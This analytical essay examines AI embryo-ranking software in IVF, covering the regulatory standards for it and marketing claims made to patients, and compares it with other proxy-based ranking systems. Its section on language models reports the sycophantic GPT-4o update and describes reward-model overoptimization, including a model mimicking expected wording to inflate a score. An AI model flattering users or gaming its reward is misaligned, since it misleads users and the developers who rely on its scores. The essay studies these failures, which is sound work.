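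A clinic could avoid part of the trade-off by using the chromosome test to rank embryos instead of discarding them. If it kept the failed embryos frozen and offered them last, the 100 patients in the example would have 64 births, the same as without the test, from about 144 transfers instead of 160. The last 60 or so transfers would produce only 5 of those births, and real embryos with abnormal results would also bring a higher risk of miscarriage. Many patients would sensibly decline these transfers. But 24 of the 100 have no other embryos, and for about 4 of them, one of the two that failed the test is viable.

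## What regulators, insurers and clinics accept as proof

Neither of the two multicenter trials of AI embryo selection showed that patients do better with it. Companies still sell ranking software legally in the United States and Europe, and some British clinics charge patients for it. The proof required depends largely on which endpoint the rules use. A company can satisfy the US device regulation by showing that its software predicts how embryos develop. The UK's fertility regulator rates treatments by whether they improve the chance of having a baby, and Dutch basic insurance covers only care proven to be effective.

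### The US device class

The FDA regulates embryo-ranking software as a medical device. The first device in this category was Eeva, the day-3 algorithm that Kieslinger and colleagues later tested in the Dutch SelecTIMO trial. Because nothing similar was on the market, Eeva's maker, Auxogyn, used de novo classification, in which the FDA reviews a new type of device and sets the rules for later devices of that type. The FDA's *De Novo Classification Request for Eeva™ System* defines the type as a prescription device that analyzes microscope images of embryos to help with "the selection of embryo(s) for transfer".

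The regulation that followed, 21 CFR 884.6195, doesn't require proof that the device achieves that purpose. A company must show that its device is safe and effective "to predict embryo development", according to Innolitics' *CHLOE BLAST*, which reproduces the wording along with FDA's summary of a later product. The company must report sensitivity and specificity, both per embryo and per patient. When users predict which embryos will become blastocysts, sensitivity is the share of eventual blastocysts they identify correctly, and specificity is the share of the other embryos they correctly predict will stop developing. The regulation sets no minimum for either number and doesn't mention pregnancy or birth.

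A company can bring a later product to market by showing that it is substantially equivalent to an existing device, known as the predicate. The company must show that the product has the same intended use, that any new technology raises no different questions of safety and effectiveness, and that the product is as safe and effective as the predicate. The company doesn't have to show that either device helps more patients have a child.

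The FDA cleared CHLOE BLAST in August 2025 and Embryo Predict in May 2026, both with a version of Eeva as the predicate, even though the SelecTIMO trial had already found no benefit for patients from Eeva.

Two products can also count as equivalent when they predict different things. Eeva labels day-3 embryos "High" or "Low" according to their chance of becoming blastocysts, while Embryo Predict scores embryos that are already blastocysts. According to the summary that FDA (2026) published, the two products still have the same intended use, because both give an embryologist extra information for choosing an embryo. Alife submitted pregnancy data, which is more relevant to patients than anything the regulation's wording requires, but the legal standard was still equivalence.

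### CHLOE BLAST and the day-5 endpoint

CHLOE BLAST, from the Israeli company Fairtility, analyzes time-lapse video up to day 3 and predicts which embryos will become blastocysts by day 5. Its main study used recordings of 703 embryos from 59 patients at three US sites. Five embryologists predicted whether each embryo would become a blastocyst, using the patient's age and grades that three colleagues had assigned. At least two weeks later, they repeated the predictions with the CHLOE score added. The study did not use the software to treat patients or measure pregnancies.

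The table shows results for embryos of good or fair quality, next to the figures Innolitics lists for Eeva. The two studies used different embryos, so the useful comparison is between grading with and without each product.

| | Grading alone | With Eeva | Grading alone | With CHLOE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 72% | 45% | 89.3% | 84.6% |
| Specificity | 39% | 76% | 24.6% | 44.4% |
| Became blastocysts, of those expected to | 43% | 54% | 56.9% | 62.9% |
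| Stopped developing, of those expected to | 68% | 68% | 67.5% | 72.1% |

Both products made embryologists more pessimistic. The CHLOE figures imply that about 53 of every 100 good or fair embryos became blastocysts. With the score, embryologists correctly identified about 9 more embryos per 100 that would stop developing, but they also wrongly predicted that 2 or 3 more future blastocysts would stop. That tradeoff is reasonable if the clinic only wants to know which embryo to transfer first, but less so if it discards the embryos that score badly.

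The study's target was very low. Fairtility needed to show that embryologists' predictions with the score had an odds ratio above 1, meaning that the embryos they expected to become blastocysts were more likely to do so than the others. The odds ratio was 5.67 with the score and 3.77 without it (95% interval 2.97 to 4.79), so embryologists who ignored the software would also have met the target. The study's embryologists worked from written grades without seeing the embryos, which probably made the software look more useful than it would be to someone at a microscope.

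In a separate test of the algorithm on its own, the AUC was 0.88 over 1,726 embryos but again lower, at 0.74, among the good and fair ones, which a clinic would be choosing between.

Blastocyst formation has an advantage as an endpoint because every embryo that stays in culture until day 5 gets a result, whether or not anyone would have transferred it. Researchers can therefore test choices among one patient's embryos. Of the 59 patients, 56 had at least one embryo that became a blastocyst. The top one or two picks included a blastocyst for 45 to 47 of these patients without the score and for 49 to 52 with it, depending on the embryologist.

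This is decent evidence that CHLOE BLAST helps with day 3 transfers, the use FDA cleared it for. But most clinics now transfer on day 5 or 6, when an embryologist can see directly which embryos have become blastocysts. Many blastocysts also never lead to a birth.

### What FDA wrote about Embryo Predict, and what the announcement emphasized

The last page of the Embryo Predict summary states that the evidence "does not support improved clinical pregnancy outcomes" compared with standard care. This fits the result of LOTUS. FDA also cautions that the results may not reflect performance in community clinics, because the product was not evaluated with embryologists of varied experience. (The same document describes the five embryologists in ROVER as having varying experience, so it's unclear how much weight this caution deserves.)

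Content Engine's product announcement, *Alife Health Receives FDA Clearance for AI-Powered Embryo Assessment*, describes IVF as emotionally and financially demanding, with US patients going through an average of three cycles before a successful pregnancy. It cites "published research" in which specialists disagreed about the top embryo 34.6% of the time, or 44% when there were three or more to choose from. Femtech Insider repeats both figures. They match the FDA summary's results for Alife's own study, ROVER, which give the share of panels in which the five embryologists did not all agree. The software did no better than the embryologists in those panels.

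MedTech Spectrum's *Alife Health Receives FDA Clearance for AI-Powered Embryo Assessment Tool* describes the product as "supported by a multicentre randomised clinical trial". That is true in the sense that the trial met its target, but according to FDA, the data don't support the claim that the software chooses embryos better than experts do. A patient who reads that experts often disagree and that a randomized trial supports the software will probably conclude that it does.

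### The European CE mark

A manufacturer needs a CE mark to sell a medical device in the European Union. The manufacturer uses the mark to declare that the device meets EU requirements for safety and performance in its stated use. The mark doesn't mean the device has led to more births.

A product can have a CE mark and still lack US clearance. The Israeli company AIVF says in *A Case Study with Perfetto Fertility Clinic* (2023) that it has a CE mark but that US law limits an AI component of its system to investigational use. Femtech World reports that Fairtility sells a related product, CHLOE EQ, in several European countries and promotes it for embryo selection.

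Du and Zhang (2026), in *AI-assisted IVF company websites*, note that the EU's AI Act would in principle class this kind of software as high-risk, which adds duties on transparency and quality management. They also examined the websites of 21 companies selling AI for IVF, as they stood in August 2023. All 21 described benefits, and 13 claimed greater accuracy. None explicitly mentioned risks from using AI, and only 7 disclosed how much data they had used to develop it.

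### Ratings and professional advice

HFEA, the UK's fertility regulator, rates optional extras, known as add-ons, mainly by whether they improve the chance of having a baby, an endpoint much closer to what patients want. HFEA's *Time-lapse imaging and incubation* gives a black rating both to time-lapse with AI or other algorithms and to time-lapse with assessment by an embryologist. A black rating means that moderate or high-quality evidence shows no effect.

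The rating "no effect" is slightly stronger than the trials justify, because they can't rule out a gain of one or two percentage points. The HFEA's advisers discussed the iDAScore trial and the trial by Bhide and colleagues in October 2024, but neither has been through the independent statistical review that the HFEA commissioned for its 2023 ratings. Still, the rating is a fair guide for a patient deciding whether to pay.

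A black rating doesn't stop a clinic from selling the treatment. In a 2023 consensus statement, the HFEA and other professional and patient bodies agreed that clinics should offer treatments without strong evidence only as part of research, at no extra charge. The HFEA says clinics must also tell patients how likely an add-on is to help and what it costs, and link to the ratings. Patients' accounts suggest that clinics often explain too little. In a survey of 1,500 patients described in the BBC's *Fertility patients sold unproven add-ons, HFEA says*, 73% had used an add-on in their latest treatment, mostly because the clinic recommended it. Only about a third said anyone had explained the possible risks.

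In the United States, ASRM advises its members to proceed with caution. Its 2026 opinion describes the current advantages of AI grading as "purely to benefit workflow" and calls for trials or other evaluations before clinics adopt AI. It also warns of commercial pressure from AI companies and from clinics that advertise unproven benefits to gain an edge. ASRM is too generous in writing that the iDAScore trial showed "no harm" from AI selection, because the trial couldn't rule out a loss of almost 8 percentage points.

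### Who pays in the Netherlands and Britain

The Dutch rule is stronger than a rating because it limits what clinics can charge for. Insured care must have proven effectiveness, and clinics may not charge patients for unproven extras. Basic insurance covers the first three IVF cycles per ongoing pregnancy, at nationally capped prices. In the UK, patients paid privately for about three-quarters of cycles in 2023, and nobody regulates the prices.

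*A paradigm shift in fertility care?* (Esca van Blarikom and Manuela Perrotta, 2026, summarized by King's Global Affairs) compares how clinic websites, newspapers and professional publications in the UK and the Netherlands present AI in IVF. Most Dutch clinics treat AI cautiously, and many refer patients to the SelecTIMO trial. Their caution also serves their own interests, since about 2,000 Dutch patients a year already go abroad in search of better odds and clinics want to keep them at home. Dutch clinics that belong to a multinational chain are less cautious. They criticize the country's rules as inflexible and sound much like British clinics when they do. So how a clinic presents AI seems to depend on who runs and funds it as well as on its country.

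British clinics more often present AI as the future of fertility care. Van Blarikom and Perrotta found one group charging £995 a cycle for its own AI tool. The group supported the tool with retrospective studies by its own staff, which showed only a marginal gain. Most of the UK clinic websites in their sample still showed the HFEA's older, milder rating for time-lapse.

The price and description match a tool called Caremaps-AI. In September 2025, Care Fertility's *Understanding your Additional Cost* listed it at £995 and still gave time-lapse an amber rating, almost two years after the HFEA had changed that rating to black. The page also cited the clinic group's own study of more than 23,000 cycles as finding a "highly significant increase in births" among patients under 38.

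By June 2026 the group was more candid. Care Fertility's *IVF add-ons* (2026) acknowledges the black rating and states that time-lapse has not been shown to improve birth rates for most patients. It then presents Caremaps, which ranks embryos by their potential to implant and lead to a live birth, as an area "where we've gone further". HFEA also gives time-lapse with AI a black rating, but a reader could easily assume from this wording that the rating applies only to ordinary time-lapse. The rating covers a type of tool, so it doesn't prove that Caremaps is ineffective, but the seller's retrospective studies are weak evidence that it works, especially after the iDAScore trial failed to confirm similar results.

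### Should clearance require proof of more births?

Regulators have good reason to let these products onto the market without proof that they increase births. The software examines pictures and never touches the embryo. An embryologist has already judged every candidate suitable and can overrule the score. Software can also save time and make grading more consistent, which ASRM compares to having the laboratory's most experienced embryologist grade every time. If FDA demanded evidence of more births, a company might need well over ten thousand patients to detect a realistic gain. Few companies could afford such a large study, and the requirement would also keep out tools that only save labor.

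LOTUS recorded no adverse events related to the software, but this is weak evidence of low risk because the count wouldn't include harm from a poor ranking. About a third of the patients in the trial's control group did not become pregnant, so when a transfer fails, nobody can tell whether another embryo would have succeeded. Only a comparison between groups can reveal this kind of harm, and the 10-point margin in LOTUS was wide enough to allow a fairly large one.

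The stronger objection is that clearance for a tool that assists embryologists can help justify a fee that patients pay in the hope of having a baby. Van Blarikom and Perrotta ask why patients should pay if the main benefit is more efficient laboratory work. In the iDAScore trial, the tool saved about three minutes per patient.

Even a modest real improvement would be expensive at £995. If a tool raised the birth rate after the first transfer by 2 percentage points, fifty patients would together pay almost £50,000 for one additional birth at that stage, and a later embryo might have produced that birth anyway. The same money would buy about four more cycles at around £12,000 each, the figure King's Global Affairs gives for self-funded patients. With one transfer per cycle and the UK average of 30 births per 100 embryos transferred, four cycles would produce 1.2 births. The HFEA suggests that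 patients consider whether further cycles would be a better use of their money than unproven add-ons.

Neither the FDA nor the European CE mark requires a company to show that its embryo-selection software improves a patient's chance of having a child. This permissive standard is easiest to defend when the laboratory buys the software to save itself time. It is much harder to defend when the clinic charges patients separately for the software, because they are then paying for a better chance of having a child.

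## The same problem in health care, online feeds and language models

Hospitals, transplant services, social media companies and AI developers also rank by proxies. Researchers and developers have described four of these systems in enough detail to compare with embryo selection. In all four, the proxy caused much of the trouble, whereas the embryo trials found no benefit even when measured by the proxy.

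### Predicting cost instead of illness

Many US health systems run care-management programs, which give patients with complex illnesses extra help such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. Because each place is expensive, the health systems use software to find the patients who need the help most. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million people a year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one of the most widely used tools, with data on 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients of a large academic hospital.

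The algorithm used one year's insurance claims to predict a patient's total medical costs the next year. The hospital automatically put forward patients with scores above the 97th percentile for the program, and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th. Cost seems a sensible label because insurers record it for everyone, sicker patients usually cost more, and the program is partly meant to save money. The algorithm didn't use race, and its cost predictions were about equally accurate for Black and White patients. Among patients with the top 5% of scores, the following year's costs averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients.

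But spending depends on how much care people get as well as how ill they are. Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions, so a Black patient had to be sicker to reach the same score. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons for the spending gap, such as trouble getting to appointments, distrust of the health system and doctors' own biases. At the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and White patients 3.8. The researchers simulated swapping healthier White patients above that percentile for sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the Black share of patients above the percentile from 17.7% to 46.5%.

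They also trained three new models on the same kind of data, changing only the label. The table describes the 3% of patients each model scored highest. Avoidable costs are those from emergency visits and hospital stays.

| Label | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
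| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

The choice of label almost doubles the share of Black patients, yet a developer comparing the first two columns might consider all three labels acceptable. *On the Inequity of Predicting A While Hoping for B* (Mullainathan and Obermeyer, 2021) argues that this kind of bias is harder to detect than others. One reason is that an accuracy test usually uses the same label as training, so a model that predicts cost well will pass.

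Doctors' review barely raised the share of Black patients enrolled. Enrolled patients were 19.2% Black, compared with 18.3% if the hospital had picked at random among patients with similar scores and 26.9% if it had picked the sickest patients at each score level. Changing the label helped much more. The manufacturer confirmed the bias in its own data on 3.7 million patients, then worked with the researchers on a label that combined health and cost, which reduced Black patients' excess of chronic conditions at a given score by 84%.

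Switching labels from heartbeats to births in IVF would probably change the rankings much less than switching from cost to illness in health care, where the gap between cost and illness was large and differed by race. Illness is still a proxy, because the program should go to the patients who would benefit most, and the health systems assume that these are the sickest.

### Five years of survival for liver patients

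In March 2018 the UK began offering most livers from brain-dead donors to named patients on a national list. *National Liver Offering Scheme*, a public page from NHS Blood and Transplant, the organ donation service, lists two aims: more years of life from the available livers, and fewer deaths on the waiting list. The scheme ranks most adults by a Transplant Benefit Score, which NHS Blood and Transplant defines as predicted five-year survival with a particular donor's liver minus predicted five-year survival on the list.

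The five-year limit came from the data. According to Narayanan, Wang and colleagues, in *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?*, the developers chose it because longer follow-up was not readily available. It works against younger patients, as an invented example shows. Suppose that a transplant would add 30 years to a 30-year-old's life and 12 years to a 65-year-old's. Over the next five years, each would live 4.5 years on average with the transplant. Without it, the younger patient would live 2.5 of those years and the older patient 1. The scores, in years, are

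30-year-old: 4.5 − 2.5 = 2.0

65-year-old: 4.5 − 1.0 = 3.5

so the older patient gets the liver. A patient group pointed out this flaw in 2015, three years before the scheme began.

About 85% of patients survive five years after a transplant, so the first number is close to 4.5 for nearly everyone. Narayanan and colleagues conclude that the score mostly measures how soon a patient would die without a transplant, although its developers had promoted it as accounting for survival after one.

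Sources disagree about how badly younger patients fare. A liver specialist told the *Financial Times* that nobody under 45 could score high enough to get priority, however ill. NHS Blood and Transplant replied that 133 people aged 17 to 39 had received livers through the score in three years, and another 285 through other routes. The specialist's claim was too strong, but the reply doesn't show that young patients have a fair chance. TechInformed's *Calls to tweak NHS liver transplant algorithm* cites BBC figures showing that younger patients wait 156 days longer on average than those over 60. Narayanan and colleagues also cite a 2024 study that found a severe bias.

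The scheme's defenders can cite fewer deaths on the waiting list, and Narayanan and colleagues accept follow-up studies showing that it saves more lives than the old system. Later data are less clear. In NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review* (2025), the share of patients who died or became too ill for a transplant within a year of joining the list was 10% to 11% before the scheme and has ranged from 6% to 12% since. Survival one year after a transplant has not changed significantly. Neither result measures how many years of life the scheme adds.

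People disagree partly about which outcome matters. Giving priority to the patients who would die soonest is defensible if the main goal is to prevent deaths on the list. But the scheme's other stated aim is to gain the most years of life, and the five-year score is much harder to defend as a way to do that.

The score also disadvantaged cancer patients. One of its models predicted that a patient with cancer would survive longer on the list than an otherwise identical patient without it, so for about three years the score rarely directed livers to cancer patients. NHS Blood and Transplant revised the estimates in 2022. Narayanan and colleagues suspect that the cancer patients in the data were younger or healthier in other ways. Survival without a transplant is hard to predict in any case, because no one can observe how long a patient who received one would have lived without it.

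### Feeds ranked by engagement

Social media companies usually rank posts by predicted engagement, such as clicks, replies, shares and time spent reading. Engagement is a proxy for what users want to see, but people also reply to posts that annoy them.

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) audited the ranking algorithm on Twitter (now X) with 806 American users. The researchers collected the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown each user and the ten most recent tweets from accounts that user followed. The users then rated all of these tweets in random order. The audit shows which tweets the algorithm selects and how people react to them, but not how a feed changes people over time, because nobody was randomly assigned to a feed for weeks.

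Compared with the most recent tweets, the algorithm's choices expressed more anger (by 0.47 standard deviations) and more hostility toward the user's political opponents (0.24). They also left users feeling worse about those opponents (0.17). When asked whether they wanted to see similar tweets, users rated the algorithm's choices slightly higher overall (0.06) but rated its political choices lower (0.18). Engagement was therefore a passable proxy for users' stated preferences on average, though not for political tweets. Twitter's own experiments had found that the algorithm increased time spent on the platform, so a company that judged it by engagement would have seen only an improvement.

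A later study of 715 X users is consistent with this. It surveyed them about their values and found that X was more likely to amplify posts that conflicted with those values than posts that matched them (Stanford University, *How 'For You' feeds amplify outrage*, 2026).

ProMarket's *How toxic content drives user engagement on social media* (2025) describes an experiment in which hiding toxic content cut daily time on Facebook by about 9%. This gives a company that uses engagement as its proxy a reason not to hide such content. But users don't necessarily prefer a feed that includes it. Northwestern University (2026) reports an experiment with a feed that gave less weight to toxic posts and to the most prolific posters. Users saw less toxic content and enjoyed the platform about as much.

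Ranking by what users say they want has its own problem. When Milli and colleagues re-ranked about 20 tweets per user this way, the feed became less angry and less partisan, but mostly because it dropped tweets from the other political side. Hostility toward that side stayed about the same. With only about 20 tweets per user to choose from, the test can't show what a platform could do with its full supply.

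Feeds also differ from embryo selection in that authors can adapt to the ranking. If angry posts reach more people, authors have a reason to write more of them, and then even a feed that shows the newest posts first contains more anger. Milli and colleagues note that their comparison would miss this effect.

### Training on human approval

AI companies train chatbots partly on human approval. In reinforcement learning, the model writes answers, each answer gets a score, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. The scores often come from a reward model, a second network trained on people's choices between pairs of answers. Users presumably want answers that are true and serve them well, but they may learn only much later whether they got one, and developers seldom find out.

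In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The company began withdrawing the update within days.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favor agreeable answers. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together "weakened the influence of our primary reward signal", which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It calls this an early assessment and doesn't isolate the effect of each change, so the ratings may be only part of the cause.

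OpenAI failed to notice the problem before release. A small group of users tried the update and seemed to like it, and its standard evaluations looked good. Some expert testers felt that the model's behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update because of the positive signals from users. Those signals measured approval, much like the new reward, so they were poorly suited to revealing that approval had become a bad guide. OpenAI says it now tests for sycophancy and will block a release over behavior problems even when user tests look good.

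### Goodhart's law and the best of n

Goodhart's law holds that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. The simplest example is best-of-n selection, in which a developer generates n candidates, scores each with a proxy, and keeps the highest-scoring one. A clinic does the same when it transfers a patient's top-scoring embryo, with n equal to the number of embryos in the cohort.

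Suppose that the outcome and the proxy both follow bell curves and that the outcome rises in a straight line with the proxy. Let ρ be the correlation between them and σ the standard deviation of the outcome. A candidate whose proxy score is z standard deviations above average then has an expected outcome ρσz above average. The highest of n scores is, on average, m standard deviations above the mean, where m is the expected maximum of n draws from a standard normal distribution. Therefore

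expected gain in the outcome = ρ × σ × m.

In this case, searching through more candidates never makes the expected outcome worse, but the returns diminish. Choosing the candidate with the highest proxy score raises that score by m standard deviations, where m is 1.16 for 5 candidates and 3.24 for 1,000. The outcome rises by only ρ times as much, so the proxy score overstates the gain.

Ranking by an intermediate endpoint does real damage only if its relationship to the final outcome breaks down among the highest scores. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a small example with three possible answers.

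| Answer | How often the model produces it | True quality | Proxy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 49% | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| Mediocre | 49% | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| Bad, but appealing to the proxy | 2% | 0.4 | 0.64 |

Across the model's ordinary output, quality and proxy score have a correlation of 0.88, which most developers would consider very good. The next table shows the results of applying best-of-n to these answers, alongside m from the bell-curve case.

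| Candidates | m in the bell-curve case | Average quality in the three-answer example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.74 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.81 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 0.84 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 0.73 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 0.47 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 0.40 |

With 5 candidates, the bad answer turns up only about 10% of the time, and the proxy mostly selects good answers over mediocre ones. With 20, the same proxy already does slightly worse than random choice. With 100, the bad answer turns up 87% of the time, and the proxy selects it whenever it appears.

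Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured this effect in 2022. They used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human judges and optimized against weaker proxies for it. As optimization increased, the gold score rose and then fell. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that they found this pattern with both reinforcement learning and best-of-n sampling.

Recent work asks how much searching a proxy can withstand. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, model the problem as choosing among normal draws with limited data from pairwise comparisons. They prove that

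gain ≤ σ × √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

K measures how far optimization has moved the output from what the model would ordinarily produce. M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. For best-of-n, K is usually taken as log n − (n − 1)/n, which is about 0.8 for 5 candidates and 8.0 for 8,192. Searching harder can still help until K exceeds the other term. After that, the data can't support a larger gain, and further optimization could make the output worse.

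Aouad and colleagues tested the effect of the amount of data, using a large gold model as the judge, much smaller proxies and up to 300,000 comparisons. They chose among as many as 8,192 answers to each prompt. The best gain they could reach grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so a developer needs far more data for a little more improvement. The pattern persisted when they added enough noise to reverse about a third of the comparisons. They leave tests with human preferences to future work.

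*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) describes a 2025 analysis by Khalaf and colleagues in which optimizing a flawed proxy can make true quality rise and then fall, improve throughout, fall from the start, or fall and then recover, depending on the proxy. The damage comes from errors that favor particular kinds of answer, because overrating every answer equally leaves their order unchanged. In one case, changing a prompt raised the score for a model's stated reasons from 23.1% to 80.0% by making the model mimic the expected wording, but the model got no more precise at its actual task of finding defects.

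### How close the comparison is

| System and proxy | Delay to the outcome | Candidates | Selective labels | Does the ranked party react? | Failure observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embryo selection, heartbeat | About 37 weeks to birth, years for the child's health | Around 5 per patient | Yes, untransferred embryos have no result | No | No visible benefit in trials |
| Care management, cost | None for illness, which was already on record | Almost 50,000 patients at one hospital | Mostly no, but costs depend on access to care | None reported | Sicker Black patients missed out |
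| Liver allocation, five-year survival | Up to decades | Suitable patients on a national list | Yes, a transplant hides survival without one | None reported | Lower priority for younger patients, extent disputed |
| Feeds, engagement | Moments for stated preferences, months or more for attitudes | Many posts per visit | Yes, unseen posts get no engagement | Yes, authors can adapt | Angrier posts, and political posts that users want less |
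| Language models, approval | Minutes to months | Up to thousands per prompt in experiments | Yes, people rate only the answers they see | Yes, training changes the model | Sycophancy, and lower quality after heavy optimization |

These fields are most alike in how they evaluate their systems. The care-management algorithm looked unbiased when researchers checked it against cost, and the GPT-4o update looked good when users rated it. An embryo trial that stops at a heartbeat also measures an intermediate endpoint instead of the final outcome, although a heartbeat predicts a birth much better than users' approval predicts good advice. Past decisions also shape the labels in several of these systems. A model trained on discarded embryos can learn what embryologists disliked, much as the care-management algorithm learned from cost data who had received less care.

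The comparison is weakest on optimization, which is much stronger in language model training than in embryo selection. An embryo model ranks the handful of embryos a patient has and doesn't affect how they develop. Training a language model against a reward changes the answers it produces, so it can find kinds of answers that were rare or absent in the original human comparisons. With so few candidates, embryo selection stays near the top of the best-of-n table, where even a flawed proxy usually helps.

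The formula also suggests why the embryo trials found so little. Suppose that the chance of success varies among a patient's five embryos with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, and that embryologists' rankings have a correlation of 0.4 with it. Choosing the embryo they rank highest then gains 0.4 × 15 × 1.16 ≈ 7.0 points over a random choice. A model with a correlation of 0.5 would gain 8.7. That 1.7-point improvement is far too small for either of the large AI trials to detect. These inputs are invented, but the trial results look much more like those of a model that adds little to embryologists' rankings than like the collapse that can follow heavy optimization of a language model.

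Weak selection can still do harm, however. If scores follow a bell curve, the top 3% of patients in the care-management program average only about 2.3 standard deviations above the mean, which is much less extreme than the top result of a search through thousands of answers. The algorithm did harm because its errors consistently disadvantaged one group. Embryo rankings are more likely to go wrong in this way than through extreme optimization. The possible bias against female embryos would be one example.

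Embryo selection would more closely resemble the language model case if laboratories began adjusting hormone doses or culture media to produce higher-scoring embryos. They could then search many more possibilities than one patient's set of embryos, and might find conditions that improve an embryo's appearance without improving its chance of becoming a healthy child.

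## How to test a ranking system before relying on it

Fairly simple tests could have revealed most of these failures earlier, but each catches only some. The table lists seven tests, with the cheap ones first so that a hopeless model fails before anyone pays for a trial.

| Test | Failure it can catch |
|---|---|
| Count the final outcome for everyone who enters the process | A method looks better because it loses people or stops counting early |
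| Collect labels that the tested method didn't select | The model has learned old habits |
| Score the ranking within each list, against the current method | The accuracy comes from differences between lists |
| Run the model without showing anyone its output | The model seldom changes a decision |
| Randomize the cases where the two methods disagree | The model's different choices are no better |
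| Justify the margin, analyze everyone and follow them to the final outcome | The harm is small enough to pass or late enough to miss |
| Keep some choices random after adoption | The model learns from its own picks |

### Outcomes and labels

Before looking at any results, the developer should choose which outcome to measure and decide whom to count. The safest rule is to count everyone from the point where the new method could first affect them. For embryo ranking, that means counting every patient who has at least two usable embryos when the laboratory chooses among them.

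The trial of NICS-AI, which ranks embryos partly by the DNA they shed, follows this rule. According to the copy of its registration on Syfrah (2026), patients enter only once they have two suitable blastocysts, and the researchers divide live births after the first transfer by the number of patients randomized. A patient who never has a transfer counts as a failure, so losing patients can't raise either group's rate.

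The developer then needs labels that the method under test did not help to select. The clearest example is a 2021 study of PGT-A by Tiegs and colleagues, which covered 484 transfers in 402 patients. Their clinics took cells from every usable blastocyst and transferred the best-looking one. The laboratory analyzed the cells only after the outcome of the transfer was known. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of the diagnostic accuracy* reports that the test classified 102 of the transferred embryos as abnormal and that none of them led to a birth.

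Zero births out of 102 is compatible with a true birth rate of up to about 3.6%. The same review describes an earlier study of this kind, from 2012, with 4 live births among 99 embryos that the test would have rejected. In *Reclaiming ‘abnormal’ embryos after preimplantation genetic testing for aneuploidy* (2026), 6 of 21 patients who had transferred embryos labeled abnormal had a live birth. That doesn't contradict Tiegs and colleagues, because patients with good news may be more likely to volunteer for an interview, one of the six had an untested embryo transferred at the same time, and at least some of the test results were mosaic.

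In embryo testing research, the choice of endpoint greatly affected how accurate the test appeared. PGDIS, an international society for the genetic testing of embryos, cites data from Tiegs and colleagues in which 40% of abnormal embryos started a pregnancy. Of those pregnancies, 42% ended very early and the rest miscarried later, so about 23 of every 100 abnormal embryos reached a clinical pregnancy. A study that used clinical pregnancy as its endpoint would have counted all 23 as test errors, even though they all later miscarried.

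The study by Tiegs and colleagues tested one version of PGT-A. Other versions may well discard some viable embryos, since the large Chinese trial found somewhat fewer cumulative births with testing. Embryologists in the Tiegs study still chose embryos by appearance. That doesn't matter much for judging a chromosome test, but a study of a model that ranks by appearance would have to choose each patient's embryo at random, and few patients would agree to that.

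Patients might agree to let a coin toss choose between two embryos that seem equally good. If the embryos' chances of success differ by no more than 2 points, choosing at random lowers the patient's chance of success by at most 1 point on average. Among patients with one smooth embryo and one grainy one, as in the earlier example, half receive the smooth embryo and half the grainy one. The two groups are alike on average in age, uterus and everything else, so a consistent difference in their success rates must come from the embryos.

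Clinics already need some rule for breaking ties. The NICS-AI trial ranks embryos with identical scores in the order the laboratory froze them. A coin toss would take no extra effort, and its result can't depend on how fast an embryo grew, as freezing order can.

Many developers label discarded embryos as failures because their outcomes are unknown, as Gilboa and colleagues did with 7,125 embryos. Their network has a second output that distinguishes discarded embryos from usable ones, which helps separate assumed failures from observed ones. But it can't identify which discarded embryos would have succeeded.

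### Within-list scores and silent running

Testing how well a system ranks embryos within a patient's cohort requires cohorts with both a success and a failure. Patients whose first transfer failed and whose second succeeded meet this requirement, but using only these patients biases the comparison against embryologists, who ranked the failed embryo first in every pair. The embryologists' AUC on these pairs is therefore 0, while random scoring would average 0.5. Pairs in the opposite order are rare because clinics usually stop after the first success.

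Patients who come back for a second child supply some pairs in the opposite order, but not enough to balance the comparison. Choosing the order of transfer by coin flip removes the bias, because the failure is then equally likely to come first whichever embryo the embryologist preferred. The near-ties can therefore be used to test the ranking system as well as to train it, although they are the hardest pairs to rank.

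If the model still looks promising, the clinic can run it on every new patient's embryos without showing anyone the scores. This reveals problems such as images the model can't score or an embryo whose score changes between two photographs taken a minute apart. It also shows how often the model's top-ranked embryo differs from the embryologist's choice. If they differ for only 5% of patients, an advantage of 20 percentage points in those patients would add 1 percentage point to the overall success rate, and the clinic may decide to stop there.

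Running the model silently, without acting on its rankings, can't show whether its choices are better when they differ from the clinic's, because the clinic doesn't transfer the embryos the model would have chosen. It does show how often the choices differ, which planners need to know for the next test and often have to guess.

### Randomizing only the disagreements

In the iDAScore trial, about two-thirds of the AI group would have received the same embryo under either method. *Randomized test-treatment studies with an outlook on adaptive designs* (Hot, Bossuyt and colleagues, 2021) describes a design in which every patient gets both assessments, but researchers randomize only those whose assessments disagree. This avoids filling most of a trial with patients who would be treated the same way in either group.

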